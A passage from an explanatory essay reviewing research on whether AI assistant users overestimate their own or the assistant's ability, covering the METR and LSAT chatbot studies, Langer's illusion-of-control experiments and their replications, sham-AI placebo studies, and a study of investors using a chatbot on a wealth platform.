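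Students seemed to understand the risk in general. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning, over half the answers they could analyse were that it depends on how one uses it. Students were less reliable about their own use. The chat logs showed that 29% of the students who were allowed to use AI had used it to draft text, but only 17% reported this a week later. Some may have been embarrassed, and others may have forgotten. A student who knows that delegating is bad for learning won't apply the lesson to herself if she doesn't think she delegated.

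### What makes feedback informative

People who learned what the assistant did for them got different feedback than those who didn't. Useful feedback comes soon enough for people to connect it with what they did, covers some work done without the assistant, and lets them tell their own contribution from the assistant's.

Fast feedback alone does little to help people learn, as the day traders who kept losing money showed. But learning is harder when feedback is delayed or when the consequences fall on someone else. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) points out that asking engineers how many hours their own AI tool saved them leaves out the time they spend on colleagues' AI-generated material. An engineer who sends out a long, careless document may save an hour and never hear about the three hours her colleagues spent on it.

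Working without AI gives people evidence of what it does for them that they don't get while using it. The Middlebury students studied something with AI and then had to answer questions on it alone, and they estimated the AI's effect accurately. Someone who uses an assistant for every task never gets this evidence. The programmers who dropped out of METR's second trial because they would not work without AI gave up the easiest way to find out what it did for them.

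Yet METR's original programmers did work without AI on many tasks and were still badly wrong. The likely reason is that no two tasks were alike. Each programmer did about 15, or roughly eight with AI and eight without. Take an invented programmer whose tasks last two hours on average, with a standard deviation of an hour and a half. A slowdown of 19% costs her about 23 minutes per task. But with eight tasks of each kind, chance alone will typically make the two averages differ by

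90 minutes × √(2/8) = 45 minutes

Even a perfect diary might not show her the slowdown, because she would need more than 120 tasks of each kind before the difference was twice what chance typically produces. Becker and colleagues could detect it because they pooled the work of 16 people. Someone who can't see an effect this size in her own results has to judge by how the work felt, and work with an assistant may feel fast because she is doing less of it.

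Feedback also has to address the user's particular error. Suppose Ana and Ben each learn that their joint score with the assistant was 13, not the 17 they had guessed. Neither knows why the guess was too high. Ana might decide that the assistant is worse than she thought, though she was right about it, and start overruling it more. Ben might decide that he is worse than he thought, and rely on the assistant more. Ana needs to take a quiz alone, on which she will score 10, not the 12 she expects. Ben needs to see the assistant's own answers marked, which will show that it scored 14, not the 17 he expects.

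Even an accurate understanding of what a tool can do may soon be out of date. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a program run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight. Someone who had learned exactly what Opus 4.6 could do for her would have had to relearn this for Fable 5.

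## Whose ability do AI users overestimate?

Ana overrated herself and Ben overrated the machine. The study of law-school reasoning problems mentioned earlier can help show which of them real users resemble. Its revised version is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025). The study's figures are mostly evidence that users misjudged the machine, though people often cite it as proof that AI makes its users overconfident.

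### Twenty questions with ChatGPT

In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside each question. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could send as many as they liked. Before and after the test, they estimated how many questions they would get right with the chatbot and without it, and how many the chatbot would get right on its own.

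| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the chatbot | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Person alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | not tested |
| Chatbot alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

People overestimated their joint score by 3.5 points. The average guess was higher than the best score anyone achieved, which was 16.

Users' average estimate of their unaided score was 11.6 both times. If they had been taking credit for the chatbot's answers, that estimate should have risen. Instead, their estimate of the chatbot's score, which was already too high, rose by 1.2 points. By the end, they overrated the chatbot by 4.1 points, slightly more than they overrated the joint result.

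They also thought, on average, that the chatbot would have scored higher without them (17.74 against 16.50). They were right, though the true difference was smaller. Unlike Ana, they believed their own judgment had lowered their score.

The average estimate of the chatbot's score may be distorted, because the answers vary more than numbers between 0 and 20 can, so a few people must have typed impossible scores. But the estimate also rose in groups whose answers show no sign of this. It went from 16.47 to 17.68 among the 59 people who scored 14, and from 16.32 to 18.00 among the 22 who scored 16. Ratings of rank also rose. After the test, people placed the chatbot above 76% of other AI systems, up from 70%, while they placed themselves above 69% of the other participants, up from 67%.

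How people worked helps explain this. About 59% described relying heavily on the chatbot, and roughly three-quarters of the messages they sent were close copies of the question. Someone who pastes in a question and submits the reply will score about as well as the chatbot, so her guess at the joint score is mostly a guess about how good the chatbot is.

People probably also overrated themselves. Jansen and colleagues (2021) gave the same questions to 3,543 people without AI, who averaged 9.45. If the chatbot users were about as able, their estimate of 11.6 was about 2 points too high. But their estimate was just as high before they used the chatbot, so the session did not cause the error.

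Koch uses this study as the central evidence that people's opinion of themselves rises with their output, but the result counts against that idea. Output was about 3.5 points higher than in the earlier unaided sample, yet people's opinion of what they could do alone did not change.

The study is weaker evidence about what happens over months. Participants had to use the chatbot on every question, so they learned nothing about how they would have managed alone, and some may simply have repeated their estimate from 40 minutes earlier. If everyday use of ChatGPT had already inflated their self-ratings before the study, the first estimate would include that inflation. Still, the search-engine studies found inflated self-ratings after a single session, so a similar effect could have appeared here.

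### People without AI overestimate too

Study 1 had no group of its own that worked without AI. Study 2 added one and offered a small bonus for accurately estimating how they had done, in case people in Study 1 had not bothered to think about it. Fernandes and colleagues analysed the answers of 452 people.

| | With the chatbot (245 people) | Without it (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
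| Average guess | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Questions wrong | 6.69 | 10.29 |
| Questions people thought they got wrong | 2.87 | 6.38 |
| Area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The chatbot users scored 3.6 points higher than the others and estimated their own scores 3.5 points higher, so both groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. On this measure, Study 2 does not support the causal claim suggested by the title of Aalto University's press release for the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

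The results are less reassuring when measured by mistakes. People with the chatbot thought they had made 43% as many mistakes as they really had, compared with 62% for people without it. Someone deciding whether to recheck her work may care more about this than about how many points she overestimated her score by. The chatbot users also had less room to overestimate, since nobody could guess a score above 20.

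Confidence in individual answers, by contrast, suggests that people with the chatbot were less overconfident than people without it. On a 100-step scale, confidence averaged about 85 with the chatbot and 75 without, while accuracy was 67% and 49%. If the scale is read as a percentage, people with the chatbot were overconfident by about 18 points and people without it by about 27. This comparison is rough because the ends of the scale were labelled "unsure" and "certain", and participants may not have been thinking in percentages.

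Whether AI made these people more overconfident depends on the measure. AI made no visible difference to discrimination, which was poor in both groups.

The two groups may not be fully comparable. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI but only 5 of the 250 recruited to work with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. The paper also reports an average score of 9.71 for the unaided group, but its breakdown of that group by experience of the law-school test implies about 9.5. The lower score would raise the group's overestimation to 4.1 points and slightly weaken the case against AI further.

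Other researchers have found that help from AI does harm calibration. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of support for memory and judgment, and those who worked unaided had the confidence that best matched their accuracy. The findings from the law-school questions therefore may not apply to every task. But neither this result nor the confidence ratings in Shaw and Nave's experiments can show whose ability people misjudged.

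### Does the Dunning-Kruger effect vanish?

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. They base this on a statistical model that tries to avoid the problem of regression to the mean. It assigns each person a level of skill, which determines both her score and her guess:

chance of getting a question right = Φ(skill)

chance she thinks she had = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

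Φ is the cumulative normal function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%. Bias and noise are each a single number for the whole group. A positive bias raises everyone's guess. Noise stands for how little people know about their own skill. Noise above 1 pulls guesses towards 50% instead of scattering them, which raises the guesses of weak performers and lowers those of strong ones. With a bias of 0 and noise of 1, people's guesses match their scores on average.

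| | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with the chatbot | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Jansen's sample, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 |
| Study 2, with the chatbot | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 |

Suppose two people have skill that would earn them 6 and 14 right answers out of 20. With the values for Jansen's sample, the weaker one guesses a score of 8.7, which is too high, and the stronger one guesses 13.3, which is slightly too low. With Study 1's values for the chatbot, they guess 9.4 and 16.7, both about 3 points too high.

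In Study 2, the bias was slightly larger in the group without AI than in the group with it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Study 1 had suggested that AI increased overestimation, because the bias was about twice as large with the chatbot as in Jansen's sample. But Jansen's participants had taken part years earlier and under different conditions, so they were a worse comparison than Study 2's group without AI.

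Fernandes and colleagues count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if the bias is above 0 and the noise is above 1. In both studies, the noise with the chatbot was indistinguishable from 1, so the effect disappeared by their definition. But the plain averages still showed it. In Study 1, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated themselves by 4.5 points and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7, and the lowest scorers were also further off in Study 2. Dolan (2025), in a news report on the research, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes low and high performers as inflating their scores by similar amounts, which does not match these figures.

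The chatbot also made participants' scores similar, which left few differences for them to misjudge. More than half of the participants in Study 1 scored 14, 15 or 16. The model's "skill" is the combined skill of a person and a chatbot, so the result provides little evidence about whether weak reasoners know they are weak. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how they did.

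### Knowledge of AI and overestimation

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" when people judge their own results with AI.

After the test, people rated their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their ability to apply it in a 31-item questionnaire. Technical understanding correlated weakly with overestimation, at 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in overestimation. Someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate her score by about 0.8 of a question more than the average person. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical appraisal, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical application. Of these four, only the 0.14 was statistically significant.

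"Brings" is also too strong for a correlation between two self-ratings. People who tend to rate themselves highly will say both that they understand AI and that they did well on the test. Researchers could check this by seeing whether people who rate their AI knowledge highly also overestimate their scores when they work without AI, but the unaided group did not get the questionnaire.

People who claimed more technical understanding of AI did not score any higher. In Study 2 they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21), though in Study 1 this link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Believing that they understand AI technically does not seem to protect people from overestimating how well they do with it. Because the understanding was self-rated, these results can't show whether real knowledge would.

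### Confidence after randomly assigned advice

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. In their second study, they randomly assigned who got advice. Participants planned four events: a staff retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it and in the AI's information. The advice was a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, but the researchers had removed some important steps.

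In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, and they asked for it 81% of the time. Those who asked became more confident in the AI, and those who declined became more confident in themselves. People who decline help may differ from people who accept it, so this comparison doesn't show how the advice affected confidence.

In the second study, 146 of 300 people received advice on the second and third events, while the rest never received any. Advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation for someone who started with average confidence in it.

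Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised people's confidence in themselves too, but the evidence for this is much thinner. On average, self-confidence after the task was the same in both groups (p = 0.999). What differed was how closely the later rating followed the earlier one, and this difference was barely significant (p = 0.042). Since the average effect was zero, the difference between the groups can be written as

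effect of advice on self-confidence ≈ −0.11 × initial self-confidence

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. A person who started one standard deviation below average would end up 0.11 higher with advice than without it, and a person who started one above would end up 0.11 lower. So advice may have reassured the doubtful and sobered the sure. A tool that inflated everyone's self-confidence would have raised the average.

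The people with advice also had better grounds for confidence. By ChatGPT's marking, their plans covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people who had worked alone. However, they did not check their plans very well, and were less likely to include the steps that the researchers had removed (17.9% against 24.7%). On average, they rated themselves no higher than the people who had worked alone.

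Among people who received advice, those whose plans followed it more closely ended up more confident in both themselves and the AI. This fits the borrowed-knowledge view, but people chose how much to copy, so those who liked the advice may have copied more of it and felt good about the result.

Everyone planned the fourth event without advice, and people who had received advice on the second and third events were no more confident about planning it than those who had not. Self-confidence fell slightly between the first event and the last, with or without advice. The experiment did not detect any change in what people believed about their general planning ability, but they received advice only twice, and planning a camping trip may feel like a different skill from planning a recruitment event. A longer experiment with tasks that are more alike might find an effect.

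There is some evidence that a chatbot can make people feel more capable. Lecture slides titled *Innovation Economics #1* describe an experiment in which ChatGPT raised self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a task well, by 0.20 standard deviations, though people used it mainly to avoid effort. Feeling capable with ChatGPT is an illusion of competence only if people expect to do equally well without it.

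### A more accurate chatbot changes the result

GPT-4o got about 68% of the law-school questions right. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and Dolan notes that the pattern could change as models become more accurate. It could even reverse while users' beliefs stay the same.

Suppose people repeat Study 2 with a chatbot that gets 19 of the 20 questions right. If they copy its answers and again guess a joint score of 17.1, they underestimate their score by 1.9 points, whereas the original participants overestimated theirs by 3.8. The difference comes from the chatbot's higher accuracy, not from people becoming more modest or better at judging the chatbot. Someone who scores 19 can overestimate by at most one point, so a study with such a chatbot could hardly find much overestimation, however much people trusted it.

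Users with the same beliefs can therefore show a large or small amount of overconfidence, depending on which chatbot researchers choose. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle study, where the chatbot was often wrong by design, access to it widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. In Study 2 of Fernandes and colleagues, where the chatbot was right about two-thirds of the time, the gap seems to have narrowed.

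Good calibration can also hide complete overreliance. For example, a user might copy every answer from an assistant that is right 99% of the time, believing it is always right. Her estimate of their joint accuracy would be only one percentage point too high, but she would accept every wrong answer, so her overreliance rate would be 100%.

These errors may remain common even as models improve, because people give harder work to a more capable assistant. On that work, it may again be right only two-thirds of the time. Users who formed their opinion of it on easier tasks would then overrate it as much as before.

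People's estimates of their own unaided ability don't have this problem. Ana overrates herself by 2 points whichever model she has been using. These estimates are therefore better for comparing studies from different years, and they are also the only direct measure of an illusion of competence.

### An experiment that could settle it

In Study 1, Fernandes and colleagues asked people what they could do without AI but never tested them without it. A decisive experiment would give some people access to AI at random, ask everyone how they expect to do without it, and then have everyone take a test without it. The effect of AI on the illusion of competence would be

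inflation = (estimate − score, for people who had AI) − (estimate − score, for people who did not)

The subtraction removes any overestimation or underestimation people would have shown on that test anyway. It also detects when people's skills decline but their opinion of themselves stays the same, an illusion that a self-rating alone would miss.

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment of this kind, and their students who had used AI guessed no higher than the others and scored somewhat better, so their inflation was slightly below zero. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes close to the same design, with 704 people who predicted their scores on a six-question final test. All the groups underestimated themselves on average, by 0.93 of a question among people without AI and 0.53 among people who had AI and no further intervention. That gives an inflation of

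−0.53 − (−0.93) = +0.40 questions

The difference is in the direction that the self-inflation view predicts and is about twice its standard error. However, it is one of several possible comparisons in the experiment, and a test across all five groups found no reliable difference. The result could come from higher predictions, lower scores or both. Discrimination was similar in the two groups, with an average area under the curve of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it.

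The two results are small and have opposite signs. Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated their joint scores with AI by 3.5 to 4 points out of 20. If AI inflated people's opinion of their unaided ability by a similar amount, experiments of this size should have detected it easily. AI could still have a smaller effect, or one that takes months to build up.

Fisman and Wang (2026), two Boston University researchers, registered a trial titled *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, planned for 7 and 8 April 2026 with about 400 students in 22 class sections. The trial randomly assigns each section to work with AI, work with other people or serve as a control. Its main outcome is how competent the students think they are. The registry entry, last updated in March 2026, contains no results.

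The group that works with other people is a valuable addition. If students feel more competent after any kind of help, the cause is a general habit of taking credit for shared work, and AI matters only because it makes help so easy to get. Because students in the same class tend to resemble one another, randomly assigning 400 students by section provides less information than assigning 400 people individually. To show that a rise in perceived competence is an illusion, Fisman and Wang would also need to find out what the students can do alone, since the students may have learned something.

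## Does a feeling of control cause the confidence?

People who use an AI assistant do part of the work themselves by writing prompts, choosing among answers and editing the result. Barber and Odean thought that similar involvement made online investors overconfident, because investors who placed their own orders felt in control of their returns. If the same happens with AI, two people who get identical answers from the same assistant could differ in confidence because one had more say in producing the answers.

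The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the idea of an illusion of control in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Later researchers have found other explanations for some of the results of her famous experiments and failed to reproduce others.

### Langer's experiments

Langer thought people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features that usually go with skill. She named four: competition, choice, familiarity and active involvement.

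Langer's best-known experiment tested the effect of choice. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes how she sold $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players to 53 office workers. Of these, 27 chose their ticket and 26 received one that matched a chooser's. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket was equally likely to win.

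To test the effect of involvement, she revealed three lottery numbers to some people over several days and to others all at once. She then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Of those who got their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. If this was an illusion, it led people to turn down a better chance of winning.

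*The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) describes Langer's competition experiment, in which 36 men bet on whether they would draw a higher card than an opponent who was working for Langer. They played four rounds and could bet up to 25 cents in each. Some faced a confident, well-dressed man, and others faced a man with a nervous twitch and a jacket that was too small. The men bet more against the nervous opponent, though both opponents had the same chance of winning. Langer also found that people were less willing to trade tickets marked with familiar letters than those with unfamiliar symbols. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* mentions another of her experiments, in which people responded differently to a device like a roulette wheel after practising on it.

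Langer and Roth (1975) tested the effect of early success, which matters for anyone whose first few tasks with an assistant go well. They had students guess 30 coin tosses and told them all they got 15 right. Students whose correct guesses came mostly in the first half expected to get 54 of the next 100 right, compared with 51 for those whose correct guesses came in random order and 49 for those who did better in the second half.

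Presson points out that Langer compared groups only with each other, not with the true odds, although she defined the illusion as expecting more success than the odds warrant. In the coin experiment, the true expectation was 50. When Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated it in 1980, people with early successes gave estimates that did not differ reliably from 50, while people with early failures gave estimates reliably below it. So the difference between the groups came at least partly from people with early failures becoming too pessimistic.

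### Other reasons to keep a ticket

A person can demand a high price for a ticket without thinking it is especially likely to win. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) suggest two reasons Langer's choosers might have done this. The choosers could pick a player they liked, and they may have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket they had picked themselves.

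People may also simply like having control. In some experiments on overconfidence, people choose between a prize they win if they score in the top half of participants and a prize they win with a stated probability. Researchers raise that probability until a person stops betting on herself, and treat the switching point as her belief about her own chances. One version of *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* shows that people overstate their beliefs by 18% on this measure because they prefer to bet on themselves. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance would switch at about 71%. In that version, this preference accounts for at least 68% of what would usually be counted as overconfidence, though another version puts the minimum at 27%.

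If such motives account for part of the illusion, it should look smaller when researchers ask people directly how much control they have. In a 1996 meta-analysis of many experiments, Presson and Benassi did find smaller effects with direct questions about control than with indirect measures. But this could have another explanation. Langer had suggested that reminding people of the role of chance makes the illusion fade, and a direct question may be such a reminder.

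A later meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). That is fairly large, but the experiments measured such different things that they may not all have involved the same illusion. Presson's own experiments support this. He gave the same people several of the standard tasks and found that their predictions of how well they would do and their judgments of how much their actions affected the outcome did not reflect a single tendency. A person can therefore expect to do well without feeling in control, or the reverse.

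### Does choosing make people think they will win?

Psychologists had trouble reproducing the ticket experiment long before Klusowski and colleagues tried. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who failed in all four of their attempts. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that they had reproduced the effect, and that Americans might be more prone to it than Kühberger's participants, who were presumably Austrian.

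They also cited an experiment by Camille Wortman in which people knew which of two marbles in a coffee can would win them the better prize. Those who drew a marble without looking felt they had more influence over its colour than those whose marble the experimenter drew. This experiment avoids the problem of ticket prices, but the people who drew also did something physical, so the result may show an effect of involvement rather than choice.

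Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, people either chose or were given numbers or colours in a lottery. These options gave them less reason to have a favourite than pictures of football players did. People rated how likely they felt they were to win, or bet on it. Choosing made no reliable difference. In one experiment, people who chose rated their chances at 5.49 out of 9, and those who didn't choose rated theirs at 5.45. In another, both groups bet 21 of their 50 cents.

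To check that the size of people's bets would show an effect of real control, the researchers also ran a lottery in which choosing a number could improve the odds. The six numbers had chances of winning from 10% to 60%, and people who could choose were free to take the best one. They did bet more, an average of 25 cents compared with 20 cents for people who received a random number. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

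In four later experiments, people who chose their box did give higher estimates than people who didn't. Participants saw identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar, and estimated the chance that it was in theirs. With three boxes, choosers said 35.6% on average and the others said 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that some people already think one box is luckier and take it if they can, so choosing need not cause any illusion.

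Suppose that 80 of 100 people correctly give each box a one-in-three chance, while the other 20 think the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. If everyone chooses, those 20 take the middle box, and the average estimate is

0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.7%

If people get boxes at random, the 20 believers get the middle box only a third of the time, and the average estimate is 33.3%. The difference is 3.4 points, about what the experiment found, even though choosing a box didn't change anyone's beliefs.

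To check this explanation, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people about the boxes before anyone had chosen. If choosing creates the illusion, people's estimate for their favourite box should be higher afterwards. In the last experiment, this estimate averaged 38.0% before a choice, 37.3% after one and 40.6% among people who had received a random box. Monson, James and colleagues repeated this experiment with 3,064 people in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (2024). They found that 20.7% of people thought the boxes had unequal chances before selection, 22.2% after receiving a box and 22.0% after choosing one. People who believed in luck and fate were more likely to think the chances were unequal.

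Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they think Klusowski and colleagues may be criticizing a simplified version of Langer's claim. Real lottery players often choose birthdays because those numbers already seem special to them, and choice may combine with other features of the game to strengthen such beliefs. Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement.

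The effect may also be stronger among gamblers. In *Opioidergic and dopaminergic manipulation of gambling tendencies*, a preliminary study of men who gambled recreationally, participants rated their chances of winning much higher when they picked the icon than when a computer picked it. But they may have picked icons they already thought were lucky.

### People with real control can underestimate it

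In Langer's experiments, people had no control, so any mistake about how much they had was an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also studied people who did have control. Another post by Collins, *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a task in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and were accurate when it worked every time.

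Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly but don't generally exaggerate it. Moore and Healy's formula for quiz scores gives much the same pattern. Suppose a person expects her clicks to work half the time and gives that expectation a weight of 0.2. She will estimate 22% when they work 15% of the time (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 15), and 78% when they work 85% of the time.

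This paper calls for caution because journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers over concerns about their data, though she denies wrongdoing. In Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, a web page about the origin of the paper's data, Moore says that Gino handled all the data files. He also reports that a direct replication of one of the three studies largely reproduced the original results.

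### Traders at four London banks

Langer's lotteries lasted a few days at most and cost people little. The best evidence that illusions of control matter at work comes from *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003), a study of 107 people at four investment banks in London. According to the investment firm Alpha Architect (2014), 52 of them were traders and the rest managed traders or were more senior.

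A Bloomberg column quoted on the website Daily Speculations describes the test. A line on a chart moved up or down every half second for 50 seconds. Participants were told that pressing the Z, X or C key might affect it, but the keys did nothing. Afterwards, participants rated their influence over the line. Some realized they had none, while others were convinced they had full control.

Traders who thought they had more influence over the chart received worse ratings from their managers and earned less. This is more informative than a laboratory bet because the researchers compared the illusion with success in a real job. But the finding is a correlation, and traders who are bad at noticing patterns in data might both misjudge the chart and trade badly, even if a feeling of control never affected a trade. The traders also all had the same keys, so the study did not test whether giving someone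 more control makes them more confident.

### How much control does an AI user have?

AI users have partial control over the quality of an answer. A clearer prompt can improve it, and editing can remove a mistake or add one. This puts them somewhere in the middle of Gino and colleagues' scale of control, where people may underestimate their control as easily as overestimate it.

Choosing among answers helps only if the user can tell which ones are good. Suppose a user asks an assistant the same question three times, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. If she can't tell the answers apart, the one she picks still has a 70% chance of being right, because choosing doesn't improve her odds any more than choosing a lottery ticket would. If she always recognizes a right answer, and the assistant's mistakes are independent, her chance of being right rises to 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. In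 practice, an assistant often repeats its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Choosing can make people overconfident even without an illusion of control. Suppose a person chooses among three drafts that all deserve a mark of 60, but her impression of each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. She picks the draft that impresses her most. The highest of three such impressions is about 8.5 points too high on average, so she will expect about 68.5 and get 60. If she had received one of the drafts at random, she would expect 60 on average. Klusowski and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, which found that people are too optimistic after choosing because they tend to choose options they already overrate.

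If writing prompts gives people an illusion of control, they should think their involvement adds more to the assistant's work than it does. In terms of scores, the illusion is

(guessed joint score − guessed assistant score) − (joint score − assistant score)

For Ana, this is (17 − 14) − (13 − 14) = 4 points. For the participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first study, it is about +0.1 before the law-school test and −0.6 after it. The study's two figures don't show much of an illusion of control, but people who write elaborate instructions may take more credit for the answers than people who paste in the question.

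Many people use an assistant every day, and Langer's effects may also fade with repeated use. According to *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, the illusion of control is not robust when people take the same gamble many times. Presson cites a 1990 experiment by Dunn and Wilson in which the illusion was weaker when more was at stake.

### Adjustable algorithms and sham AI

People are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people for accurate forecasts of students' test scores. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. In the first experiment, about a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could make limited changes.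 In another experiment, participants could adjust each forecast by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, and the limit made little difference to how many chose the model.

Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles can't correct much when the model is typically off by more than 15. People seem to have wanted some control but not to have minded how little they got. A little control may have made them think their forecasts would be much better, but a liking for control would also explain the result, as it does when people bet on themselves.

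Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts also did better, because more of them used the model, so control reduced under-reliance here. With an assistant that is often wrong, the same willingness could increase overreliance. If anything, control improved participants' opinion of the model relative to themselves, since those who could adjust its forecasts were more likely to believe that it was better than they were.

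The sham-AI experiments show that people can become more confident without any control. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), people solved word puzzles, sometimes with what they believed was an AI that adapted the task to them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally difficult throughout. People expected to do better with the supposed AI, and still believed afterwards that it had helped. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024) found that expectations stayed high even when they told people the AI would worsen their performance.

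In *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (2023), Villa, Kosch and colleagues told people that a device would improve their thinking by playing inaudible sounds, but it played nothing. In a card game, people who expected more from the device took more risks when using it. The study was small, but it suggests that such expectations can affect what people do as well as what they say.

Participants in these experiments could not steer the sham system, so a feeling of control over it is unlikely to explain their higher expectations. AI's reputation was enough to raise those expectations, which were about how well people would perform with the system, not how well they could perform alone.

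No study covered here shows that control over an AI assistant, separately from its quality or reputation, raises users' confidence. Dietvorst and colleagues varied control but mainly measured people's willingness to use the model. The researchers who used a sham AI varied what people believed about the system and gave nobody control. Eliseev and Marsh came closer by comparing searching for explanations with just reading them, but searching also takes effort and may make an answer feel familiar, so the searchers' confidence may not have come from a feeling of control.

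### Separating control from quality and reputation

To isolate the effect of feeling in control, researchers would have to show everyone the same answers. They could prepare one answer to each of 20 multiple-choice questions, some right and some wrong. Participants would type a prompt for each question and then see the prepared answer. Half would believe that the assistant was responding to their prompts, and the other half would know that their prompts had no effect. Both groups would do the same typing and thinking, so any difference in confidence would come from the belief that their prompts mattered. Participants should not choose among several answers, because they would pick the ones they overrate.

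The researchers could also vary reputation by telling a random half of each group that the assistant was a leading model and the other half that it was an old one. If control causes the confidence, people who think their prompts matter should be more confident under both descriptions. If reputation causes it, confidence should depend on the description and not on whether people think their prompts matter.

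Everyone would then guess the joint score, the assistant's score and their own unaided score, and take a similar test without help. If control raised only the guess at the joint score, people would be overrating their skill at prompting, not their unaided ability. The researchers should also include a group whose prompts actually improve the answers, as Klusowski and colleagues did with their lottery, to check that the questions can detect a real effect of control.

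The experiment would need far more people than Langer's. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, it needs about 16/d² people in each group. The average effect in the 2013 meta-analysis, 0.62, would require about 42 per group. An effect of 0.2, which is more plausible after Klusowski and colleagues' results, would require about 400 per group.

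## How investors trade once they have an AI assistant

Many investors now consult AI assistants, so researchers can test the comparison with online trading on investors themselves. Unlike an online broker, a chatbot also advises people on what to buy, so a change in its users' returns may come from its advice, the users' confidence in themselves, or both.

### Index funds on a wealth platform

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) comes closest to repeating Barber and Odean's work with a chatbot. In November 2024, the US wealth-management platform Mezzi gave its customers an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Baldinger linked customers' questions and the assistant's answers to the customers' trades and holdings. Gupta, her PhD supervisor, says in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that the data contain 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers and cover customers' linked accounts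 at several institutions.

The assistant favoured index funds, which hold shares across a whole market for a low fee. Customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When customers did not name a stock, about 90% of its buy recommendations were for funds.

Customers acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of them would have bought the same thing anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how much the advice changed what they bought. Baldinger estimated that effect using staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on people having adopted the assistant at different times.

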